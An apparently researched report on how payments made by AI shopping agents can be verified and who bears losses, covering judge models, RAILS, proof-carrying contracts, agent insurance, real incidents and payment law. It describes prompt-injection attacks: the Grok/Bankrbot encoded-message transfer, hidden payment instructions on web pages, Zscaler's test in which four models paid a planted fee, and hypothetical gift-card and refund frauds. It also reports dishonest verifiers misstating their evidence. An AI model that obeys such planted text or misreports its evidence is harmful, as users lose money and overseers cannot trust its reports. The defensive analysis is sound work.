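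In *iOSWorld*, larger judge models did not agree with people more closely than smaller ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected too many runs. A judging method that looked for evidence in one screenshot at a time could also overcount partial progress. For example, it could credit an agent for selecting size 10 even if the agent switched to size 8 before paying.

Even when a judge usually agrees with people, both can be wrong. Someone who read the record of the hotel booking without knowing which Friday the user meant could approve a booking for the wrong date, and so could the judge.

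### The judges in the payment contest

Uchibeke compared two judges, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.6, on 222,400 runs from his payment benchmark. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.772 overall. It was 0.991 at the first contest level but 0.167 at the third and 0.521 at the fifth.

Kappa can be very low when an event is rare, so the figure of 0.167 is less alarming than it looks. At that level, only 13 of the 15,969 runs without a policy check contained a payment request. As an invented example, suppose two judges each flag 12 of 16,000 runs, with 2 runs in common. They agree on 99.875% of all runs, but they would agree on 99.850% by chance, so kappa is about 0.17. Each judge misses 10 of the 12 runs the other flags.

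Because a program had recorded every transfer, Uchibeke could also check the judges' answers against those records. Grok found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes and raised 3 false alarms. Mistral found 64.4%, missing 3,356, and raised 139 false alarms.

These percentages imply about 9,400 confirmed outcomes. Only 140 runs at the three middle levels sent money to a forbidden recipient, so nearly all the rest must come from the first and fifth levels, where any completed transfer counted. The judges agreed almost perfectly at the first level, so most of the cases Mistral missed were probably at the fifth. There, 3,683 of the 5,362 runs with a successful payment sent money to the bank's own mailboxes. If Mistral classed those payments as harmless, it may have applied a different definition of success rather than overlooked them.

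A system with two judges also needs a rule for when they disagree. This pair would have caught at least 99.1% of the outcomes if either judge could raise an alarm, but at most 64.4% if both had to agree.

Uchibeke had planned to compare the judges with human labels on about 300 runs but did not complete this check. The judges also accounted for 47.4% of the text that all the models in the benchmark read and wrote. He based his main results on the recorded transfers instead of the judges' verdicts, which is possible only when success leaves a record that software can read.

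### Can injected text sway the judge?

A model judge can be vulnerable to prompt injection, as a shopping agent can, because the reports, logs and web pages it reads may contain injected text. An agent that gets paid when the judge approves its work, or the company that runs the agent, has a reason to plant instructions there. Tomašev and colleagues list this threat but do not measure how often it would work. Uchibeke cites a study by Gao that found judges unreliable under deliberate attack, though those judges assessed attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, not purchases.

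Text that contains no instructions could also mislead a judge. In Uchibeke's contest, fake verification results fooled some payment agents, and a judge reading the same conversation would also have to tell them from real ones.

Software can make this easier by giving the judge signed receipts and logged tool calls separately from the agent's own account. The judge would still have to read some text from the merchant, such as its description of what it sold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a vote among several agents could make the judgement more robust. This works best if the agents make different mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues also warn about relying on only a few underlying models. If all the judges ran on the same model, a single planted sentence could mislead them all.

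## Can payment wait until the task has been verified?

Yes, the buyer can pay into escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until a stated condition is met. Escrow stops a merchant from taking the money and sending nothing, and it assures the merchant that the buyer can pay. But somebody still has to decide whether the condition has been met, and a wrong decision sends the money to the wrong party.

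Suppose escrow holds the $95 for the shoes. If a carrier's delivery scan releases the money, the merchant gets paid even when the box contains the wrong size. If the release requires the user's approval, a dishonest user can keep the right pair and withhold the money. Releasing the money only when the right shoes arrive would be fair to both sides, but somebody they both trust would have to open the box to check.

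Whoever decides whether to release the payment may also have interests of their own. According to de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, an evaluator agent in Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol earns a fee for deciding whether to release the money from escrow. TessPay and A402 instead rely on records of the work, but this doesn't help when the records are genuine and the purchase they describe is the wrong one.

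Other proposals grade the evidence, demand a mathematical proof, pay people to find mistakes, or insure the user against specific breaches.

### RAILS: a minimum grade of evidence

RAILS, the protocol that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, makes the decision and sends instructions to the escrow service, card network or other payment system that holds the money.

Before work starts, the parties sign a document called the Obligation Object. It contains the task, the actions the agent must and must not take, the acceptance criteria, the evidence required, and the people or programs that will check it. It also specifies what happens to the money after each possible verdict and how long the parties have to appeal. Once they have signed, any change requires a new document.

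In one example, a user asks an agent to replace a laptop charger. The payment credential allows up to $60 at approved merchants. The obligation also requires the charger to supply 100 watts, which the credential doesn't specify. The agent buys the 65-watt version for $45, and the merchant ships what the agent ordered.

RAILS sorts the evidence for such a purchase into six grades.

| Grade | What it is |
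|---|---|
| SELF | The agent's own report |
| SIGN | A statement the agent has signed |
| WIT | A signed statement from an outside witness |
| REC | A signed receipt from an outside system with no interest in the result |
| ATT | An attestation from protected hardware |
| PROOF | A cryptographic proof that a computation was correct |

The grades run from weakest to strongest, except that neither WIT nor REC ranks above the other. The parties choose the lowest grade they will accept, called the floor, and can set different floors for different questions.

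Each verifier, which may be a program, a language model or a person, returns a verdict and a list of the evidence behind it. The weakest item on the list sets the grade of the verdict. The verdicts then go to a weighted vote:

weight = *W* if the verdict's grade reaches the floor, and 0 otherwise

Here *W* reflects the verifier's past reliability. In the charger example, a model judge accepted the agent's report that the charger matched the request, but its verdict had the grade SELF and so did not affect the decision. Another verifier compared the 100 watts required by the obligation with a third-party specification for the shipped charger and reported a failure, which became the decision.

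A majority vote doesn't fully explain that decision, since the verifier that confirmed the shipment had voted to pass. It also doesn't fully explain the verdict in the paper's longer example, where a coding agent fixes a bug for $1,500 but adds a software package that the obligation forbids. One check of the rules fails and two others pass, yet the combined verdict is that the agent broke the rules. The paper leaves conflicts between verifiers to the operator's settings, so one failed requirement is decisive only if the operator adds a rule to make it so.

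The coding example shows that a decision can split the payment. The agent's provider receives $1,300, the client keeps $200 to cover the cost of removing the package, and $500 of the provider's own money stays locked during a 24-hour appeal period.

#### A $40,000 part

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan open their paper with a procurement agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and pays for it. They use the case only as an opening illustration. The version below applies their rules to invented details, in which a factory needs a pump that withstands 40 bar of pressure and hires another company's agent to buy it.

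1. The factory, the agent's provider and the seller sign the obligation. It requires a new pump that withstands 40 bar, for at most $40,000, and a signed result from an independent test laboratory. The floor is REC for releasing the money and WIT for showing that the agent had authority to buy.
2. RAILS scores the risk of the order from the sum involved, the agent's authority and past record, the vagueness of the request, how hard the purchase is to undo, and the sensitivity of the field. The score puts the order in one of four bands. The operator sets the boundaries, but $40,000 would probably fall in one of the upper two, which call for several verifiers, a delay and collateral. The top band adds a human arbiter.
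3. The factory pays $40,000 into escrow, and the agent's provider posts collateral.
4. The agent orders a pump. The laboratory tests it on arrival.
5. The verifiers give their verdicts.

| Verifier | Evidence and grade | Pump withstands 40 bar | Pump withstands only 25 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority check | The factory's signed mandate (WIT) | Pass | Pass |
| Delivery check | The carrier's signed record (REC) | Pass | Pass |
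| Pressure check | The laboratory's signed result (REC) | Pass | Fail |
| Model judge | The agent's report (SELF) | No weight | No weight |

6. RAILS sends a provisional instruction to the escrow service. It becomes final when the evidence meets the floor, the verifiers' combined confidence is high enough, no conflict between them remains, and the time for appeals has run out.

If the pump withstands 40 bar, escrow releases $40,000 to the seller. If it doesn't, whether a refund is fair depends on the order. A seller who promised 40 bar and sent a 25-bar pump should take it back and refund the factory. If the agent ordered the 25-bar model by mistake, the seller kept its promise, so it would be fairer to pay the seller and compensate the factory from the collateral, if there is enough.

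The charger example does not address this problem. RAILS assigns the fault to the agent but instructs the card network to hold the payment and prepare to reverse it. A merchant who shipped the item ordered would therefore wait for the money and might lose it.

If the laboratory never sent a result, RAILS would mark the obligation as unverifiable and issue no payment instruction, so the escrow agreement needs its own rule for what happens to the $40,000.

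#### Good evidence for a wrong verdict

The central rule of RAILS is that no settlement with significant money at stake may be based on evidence below the floor. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that their design obeys this rule, but acknowledge that the proof follows immediately from the definitions, because the software discards any verdict below the floor.

The rule controls the grade of the evidence but doesn't ensure that the verdict is true. If the laboratory tests the wrong pump, its signed result still has the grade REC, and the money goes out. The same happens if the agent mistakenly writes 25 bar into the obligation. In the shoe example, an obligation for size 10 at no more than $120 would allow payment for the $118 pair.

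The grades are also less objective than they look. Evidence graded REC is supposed to come from a system with no interest in the result, but in the charger example the merchant's own shipping receipt gets that grade, even though the merchant is waiting to be paid. An operator who followed the example could release a payment based on the merchant's own claim that it shipped the item.

RAILS also relies on each verifier to list the evidence it used. A language model could unintentionally get this list wrong, since its account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate. Showing the model only evidence that reaches the floor would be safer.

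#### Tests on synthetic cases

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan report a working reference implementation and three tests, all on synthetic data. They report no trial with real purchases. Oddly, their list of future work still includes a reference implementation.

In the first test, nine models judged 180 invented reports of finished software work. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models approved between zero and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that approved none of it were being cautious rather than recognizing defects, and they also approved only 41.7% to 50% of the legitimate work. In 30 cases built as matched pairs, no model approved the honest report more often than the defective one.

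With RAILS, the number of approved defects fell to zero for every model, because RAILS rejects a self-report without supporting evidence whether or not it is true. When the evidence included an attested log that named the failing tests, every model caught every defect without RAILS. The improvement therefore came from refusing to pay on weak evidence, which any escrow agreement could do with a simpler rule.

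That refusal can block every order if the floor is the same for all of them. In a second test, with simulated orders from $1 to $100,000, no orders cleared under a fixed floor of ATT. When the floor rose with the amount at stake, 40.7% of the orders cleared, and 99.9% of the money still required ATT or better. Both figures are consistent with a cut-off near $100, because the simulation gave each tenfold price range the same number of orders. About 40% of the orders therefore cost less than $100, and they accounted for about 0.1% of the money. With such a cut-off, the $95 shoes would clear on signed evidence that ranks below ATT.

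The third test included verifiers that lied about the evidence they had used. Audits always caught them eventually, but a dishonest verifier could decide many purchases before then. Detection took a median of about 547 rounds when auditors checked 2% of cases and about 46 when they checked 40%.

Standard x402 payments can't be reversed, although de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe x402 payments as reversible until a decision becomes final. To allow reversal, the money would have to stay in escrow throughout the appeal period, which would remove much of the speed that makes x402 attractive.

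### Proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent prove each action is allowed before taking it. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, setting out clauses that must always hold, a goal whose proof releases the money, and the tools the agent may use. The agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed software environment that holds the money and any sensitive documents. The agent attaches a proof to every tool call, and the Airlock runs the call only if a small checking program accepts the proof.

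In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and get a visa. The budget is €2,000, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a separate €300 for the agency.

The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking doesn't run. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock recorded the first answer. A hotel rated 8 goes through at €900. Later, an email contains planted text instructing the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that call too. It blocks these calls because their proofs fail, not because it detects the commission or the planted text.

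#### What the agent has to prove

The agent can't see everything, and a tool may have several possible results. It therefore has to prove that the clauses survive all of them. If *s* is the current state of the contract's records, *s*′ is any state that could arise during the call, and C stands for the clauses, the agent proves that

for every *s*′ that the tool's description allows from *s*, C(*s*′) is true

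and it does this for every *s* that is consistent with what it can see. With €900 already committed, a booking capped at *m* euros keeps within the budget if 900 + *m* ≤ 2,000. A valid proof therefore exists for €1,100 but not for €1,101. The agent also has to prove that the tool's description covers the call at all. Otherwise, a call with no described results would pass automatically.

The main theorem applies to any agent, including a hostile one. If the paper's assumptions hold, then:

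- the protection that the parties specified holds in the real world from the start of the contract until it closes;
- a payout happens only if the goal was true when the payout began;
- the contract terminates only for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa;
- if there is a deadline, either the payout or the termination has begun by then.

The theorem promises that a refund will begin, but a bank could still fail to complete it.

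#### The assumptions about tools

The assumptions concern the proof checker, the Airlock and its control software, the agent's isolation from the outside world, the wording of the contract and the tools, but not the agent's honesty or skill. The two that matter most in a purchase are that each tool's description covers everything that can happen during a call, including changes other people cause, and that the contract's records continue to match the real world.

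Suppose that, according to the booking tool's description, a hotel will charge no more than the amount in the call, but one hotel adds a €50 tourist tax at the desk. The agent could correctly prove that a booking brings the total to €1,980, but the family would pay €2,030, and the Airlock would not detect the extra charge.

The goal has a similar weakness, because it requires confirmed bookings, and a hotel can confirm a room and still turn the family away. Ciliberto and colleagues treat the hotel's promise as a further assumption and say the parties should name someone responsible for it. They also point out that a contract for a flight and a hotel might not require the dates to match, so an agent could prove it had fulfilled the contract even if the trip was useless.

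The contract can appoint an expert, such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, to settle questions that no formula can, and its answer then counts as true. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from such a model. Recording the first answer prevents an agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a favorable one, but it also makes a mistaken answer permanent.

Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their definitions and theorems in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, but they report no experiments with agents. They say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time and what the whole system costs. So far, the travel session illustrates the design but doesn't show that agents can work this way.

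#### A clause that could catch the $118 shoes

The clauses can be more precise than AP2's ready-made limits. A contract for the shoes could name both sellers, require the agent to ask each for a price, and forbid an order if a cheaper matching pair is on record. It could also require that any "out of stock" claim come from the seller of the pair it describes. The false claim in the $118 listing would then not count, and the agent couldn't prove that the order was allowed.

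This works because the user has named the sellers. If the contract only compared recorded prices, an agent that never visited the cheaper shop could easily satisfy it. Someone would also have to write the contract and connect both shops to the Airlock, which is a lot of work to save $23. Travel agencies and companies that make the same kind of purchase every week could reuse a template.

Under the travel contract, the agency may work for 30 days before it receives the €300, and it gets nothing if the consulate refuses the visa, even if the agency did everything correctly.

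### Paying people to find mistakes

Under a third approach, an agent's result stands unless someone challenges it. The agent's provider and the challenger each put money at risk, and the loser forfeits some of it. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan cite Operator, a 2025 protocol by Shi and Joo, as an example. By their account, a dispute in Operator can escalate through several rounds, and both agents and verifiers lose money when they are wrong. Because this approach relies on incentives for protection, it assumes that people respond to them rationally and that honesty costs less than dishonesty.

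Challengers must also expect to earn enough to make looking worthwhile. Suppose an inspection costs *c*, a fraction *e* of tasks contain an error, and a successful challenge earns *R*. Someone who inspects every task and never makes a mistake breaks even when

*e* × *R* = *c*

In an invented example where inspecting a pair of shoes costs $10 and 5% of orders are wrong, the reward has to be at least $200, more than twice the price of the shoes. The reward has to increase as agents make fewer errors, reaching $1,000 at an error rate of 1%.

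The same formula gives a small reward when anyone can repeat the computation for a fraction of a cent. Stake-and-challenge schemes therefore suit digital work with public inputs and one correct answer. A challenger can't inspect a parcel in someone's hallway, and most people wouldn't want challengers to see their medical bookings.

The seller has to wait for payment until the challenge period ends. An honest seller also has to lock up a stake and defend itself against mistaken challenges. If nobody finds it worthwhile to check the work, the buyer bears the loss from any error.

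### Insurance on recorded facts

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the merchant gets paid as usual and a separate reserve is used to compensate users. The company that provides the agent deposits this reserve and registers promises about the agent's behaviour. If the agent breaks a promise, a program on a blockchain pays users from the reserve.

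A promise has to be a rule that software can check against the agent's log. The researchers implemented five kinds:

- no destructive action without permission;
- no action outside an agreed scope;
- no payment to an unapproved merchant or above a cap;
- no data sent to unlisted recipients;
- no more than a set number of actions or a set total.

The provider fixes the payout for each promise in advance. In the paper's example, an email assistant may write only to listed people, and each breach triggers a payout of 0.1 ether, a digital currency. The reserve starts at 1 ether, enough to pay ten claims before the provider has to add money.

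#### From complaint to payout

1. While the agent works, software records each tool call, its result and any approval. It regularly sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log, so the provider can't later change the recorded part unnoticed.
2. A user who believes the agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond.
3. The provider has three days to send the log. If it sends nothing, or the log doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins.
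4. An independent verifier runs the registered rule on the log. The same log always gives the same verdict.
5. If the rule was broken, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

Users often have to complain about a company that holds the evidence, and the three-day rule addresses this problem. But Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installed the recording software correctly and that the agent can't bypass it. They exclude attacks on the recording, although the provider pays for every breach the software records.

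#### How many breaches the rules detected

On three public benchmarks, the rules detected a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the misses happened because the evidence was in ordinary conversation, such as a sentence in which a user gave consent. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record such facts as structured data, detection rose to 79.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

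Even a small false-positive rate matters if breaches are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain a breach. At the original rates, the rules would flag about 64 of those 100 and about 60 of the 900 clean runs, so almost half of the alarms would be false. The provider would pay for any false alarm that became a claim. A user with a genuine complaint could also lose the bond because the log doesn't contain the fact that proves it.

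The researchers also ran the system outside the benchmarks. They connected it to two widely used agent programs and handled 16 test claims over 13 sessions on the Base blockchain. These tests show that the claims process works, but not how often real users would need it or whether providers could afford it.

#### What the insurance leaves out

The insurance covers a bad result only if the agent broke a stated rule. The $118 shoes come from an approved merchant and cost less than the $120 cap, so the user would have no claim. If the merchant packed a size 8, the agent's log would still contain an order for size 10. The insurance could help if an agent bought the shoes twice after a timeout, because a promise could limit the agent to one payment and the log would contain two.

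A payout fixed in advance may also be far from what the user lost, the same problem that Hua and colleagues find in current compensation. A payout of $100 would cover the second pair of shoes but leave most of the loss on a $40,000 pump uncovered.

Users could also collect the money by tricking an agent into breaking a promise. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should follow its rules even when a user plants instructions. The risk gives providers a strong reason to promise little, or to offer payouts too small to be worth the effort.

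### Splitting a task and passing parts on

A holiday is harder to verify than a pair of shoes because it combines exact requirements with matters of taste. Tomašev and colleagues advise splitting a task into parts small enough to check, which would help here. They also classify tasks by how easy the result is to verify and to undo. Software can easily check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research needs a trusted agent or expensive supervision. An irreversible action, such as a financial trade, calls for stricter limits on authority and clearer liability.

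When booking a holiday, for example, the agent could reserve a refundable hotel first and let the user look at it, since a mistake there costs little. It could then check the dates and buy the non-refundable flight last. Escrow could release the money for each part separately, so payment to the hotel wouldn't have to wait for the flight.

Splitting a task can hide mistakes in how the parts fit together. The flight and hotel may each match their instructions, yet the plane lands a day after the hotel booking starts. Somebody has to check the whole plan before the agent takes the first step that it can't undo.

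Agents may also pass parts of a task to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in the chain may carry out any request that breaks no obvious rule. A small misunderstanding by the first agent can then travel down the chain unquestioned. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context. They also propose that each agent check the work of the agent it hired. This helps catch poor work, but an agent that misunderstood the request will check for the wrong thing.

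RAILS treats every handover of work between agents as a new obligation with its own signatures, evidence and verdict. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan give the example of a company's agent that has to book freight below a fee ceiling. It hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent, which agrees to fees above the ceiling. Separate obligations would show whether the broker passed the ceiling on, but not how to divide the loss if it didn't and the company's agent failed to notice. The paper lists how to assign fault along such a chain as an open problem.

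Every handover can also add a delay. If the broker gets paid only after the company verifies the booking, the broker has to pay the carrier with its own money or make the carrier wait too.

### Who pays for the wait, and for which purchases

The proposals divide these costs differently. The last column is a judgement based on how each proposal works, because there is no evidence on any of them from ordinary shopping.

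| Approach | Who bears the delay | Who bears an error | Who bears a dispute | Purchases it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS | The seller, and the agent's provider through its collateral | The party that the verdict blames, even if the verdict is wrong | The parties, who need new evidence for an appeal | Expensive goods that an outsider can test |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The contractor, until it proves the goal | Whoever accepted responsibility for the assumption that failed | Whoever the contract's wording disadvantages | Repeated bookings from a template |
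| Stake and challenge | The seller, until the challenge period ends | The losing side, or the buyer if nobody looks | Both sides, through their stakes | Calculations that anyone can repeat |
| Verifiable agent insurance | The user, who waits for compensation | The provider up to the fixed payout, and the user beyond it | The user, who risks the bond | Any purchase where the main worry is a broken spending rule |

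The more elaborate verification schemes cost too much for small purchases. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that a $5 task doesn't justify six verifiers and protected hardware. Neither does a web request that costs a tenth of a cent. For a purchase that small, it makes more sense for the buyer to accept an occasional loss and stop using a seller that sends bad data.

The RAILS paper also concedes that RAILS adds little when the customer can easily check the result. Much everyday shopping is like this. A buyer can see within a minute whether shoes are a size 10, so holding the payment until the return period ends would protect them about as well as a panel of verifiers. The merchant would have to wait for the money, perhaps for weeks, and would probably charge more for the shoes.

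## What has happened in real use, and who pays when an agent buys wrongly?

Few losses by agents in real use are well documented. Two large ones in 2026 were cryptocurrency transfers rather than purchases, one caused by manipulation and the other by a mistake. Security companies have found public web pages with hidden instructions for agents to make payments, but they have not shown that any agent outside a test followed them.

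When an agent buys the wrong thing within the limits its user approved, the user will usually bear the loss unless the shop accepts a return. Laws on unauthorised payments mainly protect people when someone else uses their card or account without permission, and a user who delegates a purchase has given permission.

### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot, an automated service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, reported sending 3 billion DRB tokens to an outsider. The tokens came from a wallet assigned to Grok, the chatbot on X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted an encoded message to Grok, which decoded it and posted the result. The decoded text was a request for Bankrbot to send the tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out.

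Bankrbot accepted text written by a language model as an order from the wallet's owner, and the transfer went through without anyone stealing the wallet's private key. A fixed list of permitted recipients, like the one in Uchibeke's payment contest, would have stopped the transfer if nobody could change the list by posting a message. That condition matters because ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* describes the attacker first giving the wallet a membership token that unlocked broader transfer powers.

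The transfer is well established, since it appears on the blockchain and Bankrbot reported it. CryptoSlate pieced together the explanation from posts on X, so it is less certain. The AI Incident Database also lists the case, but its entry collects press articles and adds little independent evidence.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. ThreatCluster estimates their value at $175,000 and reports that 80% was returned after people identified and contacted the attacker, which would leave a loss of about $35,000. The recovery depended on finding the attacker and getting their cooperation, because a blockchain payment has no card issuer that can reverse it.

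### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and X account. Its operator gave it $50,000 and let it trade. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who asked for money.

The operator, who writes as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, describes how one of these gifts went wrong:

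1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call was longer than the 200 characters allowed.
2. The operator started a new session. The agent still had its saved notes, but none of them mentioned the 52 million tokens.
3. The agent read its old conversations and resumed its habit of giving money away.
4. Somebody asked for about $320, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens.
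5. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed that everything in the wallet was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

The operator considered prompt injection and rejected it. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* and SolanaFloor also treat the transfer as an error. Finance Magnates describes an agent that sent a thousand times the intended 52,439 tokens. The operator's account is first-hand and detailed, but the reports differ on the transfer's value, which is $250,000 in Finance Magnates, $441,000 in SolanaFloor and about $450,000 in the operator's account.

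The higher figures also overstate what the tokens could have sold for. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for them, because there were too few buyers. Finance Magnates found no indication that anyone reversed the transfer. The operator recovered financially, but in a way that someone whose agent overpaid for a hotel could not expect. Publicity about the mistake increased trading in the token, and the wallet earned a fee on every trade and held more than $300,000 by the end of the day.

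This kind of mistake needs a different remedy from the Grok case. A cap of $500 per transfer would have helped, as long as ordinary software enforced it and calculated the value of the tokens itself. A list of permitted recipients would not have helped, because the agent was supposed to give money to strangers. The operator suggests checking the balance before and after each transaction.

### Payment instructions on public web pages

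Google searched for indirect prompt injection in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion web pages. Software first looked for phrases typical of these attacks, Google's Gemini model then classified their purpose, and people reviewed the remaining matches. Many early matches were harmless, such as articles that quote attacks to explain them.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Most of the injected text was unsophisticated, and the report's categories include pranks, search promotion, data theft and file deletion, but not payments. The archive also leaves out most social media, where the attack on Grok happened.

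Security companies did find payment instructions. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, reported four cases in March 2026. Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attacks it detected, compared with 28.6% for attempts to make a model produce irrelevant text. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live pages, two of them about payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes another payment scam.

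The reports overlap, so adding up their cases would count some twice.

| What the hidden text asked an agent to do | Reported by | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | Unit 42 and Sewani | The same website appears in both reports |
| Buy running shoes advertised at $45 | Unit 42 | Zscaler links the website to the licence scam below |
| Pay $3 for a software licence | Zscaler | Ten related websites, including the shoe page |
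| Subscribe to a paid plan | Unit 42 | None reported |
| Donate through a payment link on a site for 3D models | Unit 42 | Similar in method to the next case |
| Donate through a payment link on another site | Sewani | Similar in method to the previous case |

The shoe-page case resembles the invented running-shoe purchase, but it uses a planted instruction instead of a false stock claim. AP2's merchant limit would block the payment if the user had permitted only other sellers.

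#### Did any agent pay?

None of these reports identifies a real agent that paid. Unit 42 rates attacks by the attacker's intent because it has little ability to see which ones succeed. Sewani considers the $5,000 page ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the payment link and the steps. But a prank could be just as specific, so the text alone does not show whether its author expected to be paid.

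Zscaler came closest to testing the effect. The licence scam it studied is disguised as documentation for a software package and presents the $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error. The researchers built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

No real money was at risk in this test, although Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact". The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had sent it.

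In a second test, Zscaler asked the same number of models whether a fake cryptocurrency site was genuine. No model accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the official site. Without the official site, one model accepted the fake when it was shown with other web sources, and a different model accepted it when it was shown alone.

All three companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. They offer good evidence that the pages exist but weak evidence that the pages have caused harm.

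#### Fraud that hasn't been observed

Unit 42 has also published two retail fraud scenarios, written by its researchers with help from language models. In one, a coupon site leads an agent to add a gift card for the attacker to the user's order. The user misses it because the confirmation screen shows only the total. In the other, a product page leads an agent to get a refund without returning anything.

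These cases are hypothetical. The first depends on a badly designed screen, and the second on a shop that lets a customer's software skip its return checks. But they show how a merchant could lose money. A customer who later found the gift card on a bank statement might dispute the payment, and the shop could lose both the sale and the value of the card.

### What six banks want to change

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks warn of more fraud, scams and disputes. They call the division of liability "unclear and inefficient" and say that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved.

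A card dispute normally involves the cardholder, the card issuer, the merchant and the merchant's bank. A purchase made by an agent also involves the company that runs the agent, and perhaps a separate company that developed the model. If the agent misread the size on a page, the merchant is not at fault, but the company responsible may have no role in the dispute process.

InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the banks' proposals. The banks want all parties to help resolve disputes, liability to reflect where the risk or mistake entered the transaction, and records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) describes a record running from the customer's request to the result of the payment.

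In the shoe example, the proposed rule on liability would point to a different party for each cause:

- If the seller falsely wrote that the $95 pair was unavailable, the mistake entered with the seller.
- If the agent misread an honest page, it entered with the agent's provider.
- If the user set a $120 limit and did not care which pair they got, there may have been no mistake.

An investigator would need the text the agent read, as well as the user's request and the order, to tell these cases apart. The seller could correct the listing before anyone complained, so somebody would have to save a copy of it at the time of purchase.

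InfoCom explains that the banks also worry that agents may favour products or payment methods because they bring the provider a higher commission or cost less to process. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* adds that agents may type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods that protect them less if something goes wrong.

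The proposals are voluntary and have no timetable. They cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* mentions a planned second paper on how to apply them. The banks handle disputes and sometimes pay for them, so they would benefit from a rule that moved some of the cost to agent providers.

### When does the law treat a payment as unauthorised?

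A user may have approved an agent's shopping in general without wanting the particular order it placed. US, UK and EU payment laws were written for people using cards and accounts, and they cover purchases by a thief more clearly than an agent's mistaken purchases.

#### United States

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If the consumer gave someone the means of access, that person's transfers generally do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

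The Truth in Lending Act has a similar test for credit cards and limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The test also depends on whether the person who used the card had implied or apparent authority.

A claim over the $118 shoes would probably fail both tests, because the user authorised the agent to buy shoes and received a pair. The user would have a stronger claim if a hidden instruction made the agent send $5,000 to a stranger, because they would get nothing in return and could argue that the attacker started the payment. The bank could respond that the user's own software sent it, using access the user had provided. Neither Act mentions AI agents, so a court or regulator would have to decide between these arguments.

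The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, sees potential gaps in how both laws apply to purchases by agents. Its paper does not call for immediate new regulation.

Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, even if the agent had authority to buy them. This right applies if the merchant sends the wrong size, but not if the agent orders the wrong size.

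#### United Kingdom and European Union

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive have mostly the same rules on authorisation and refunds. A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank or other payment provider. The provider normally has to refund an unauthorised payment, but the payer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, and more if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

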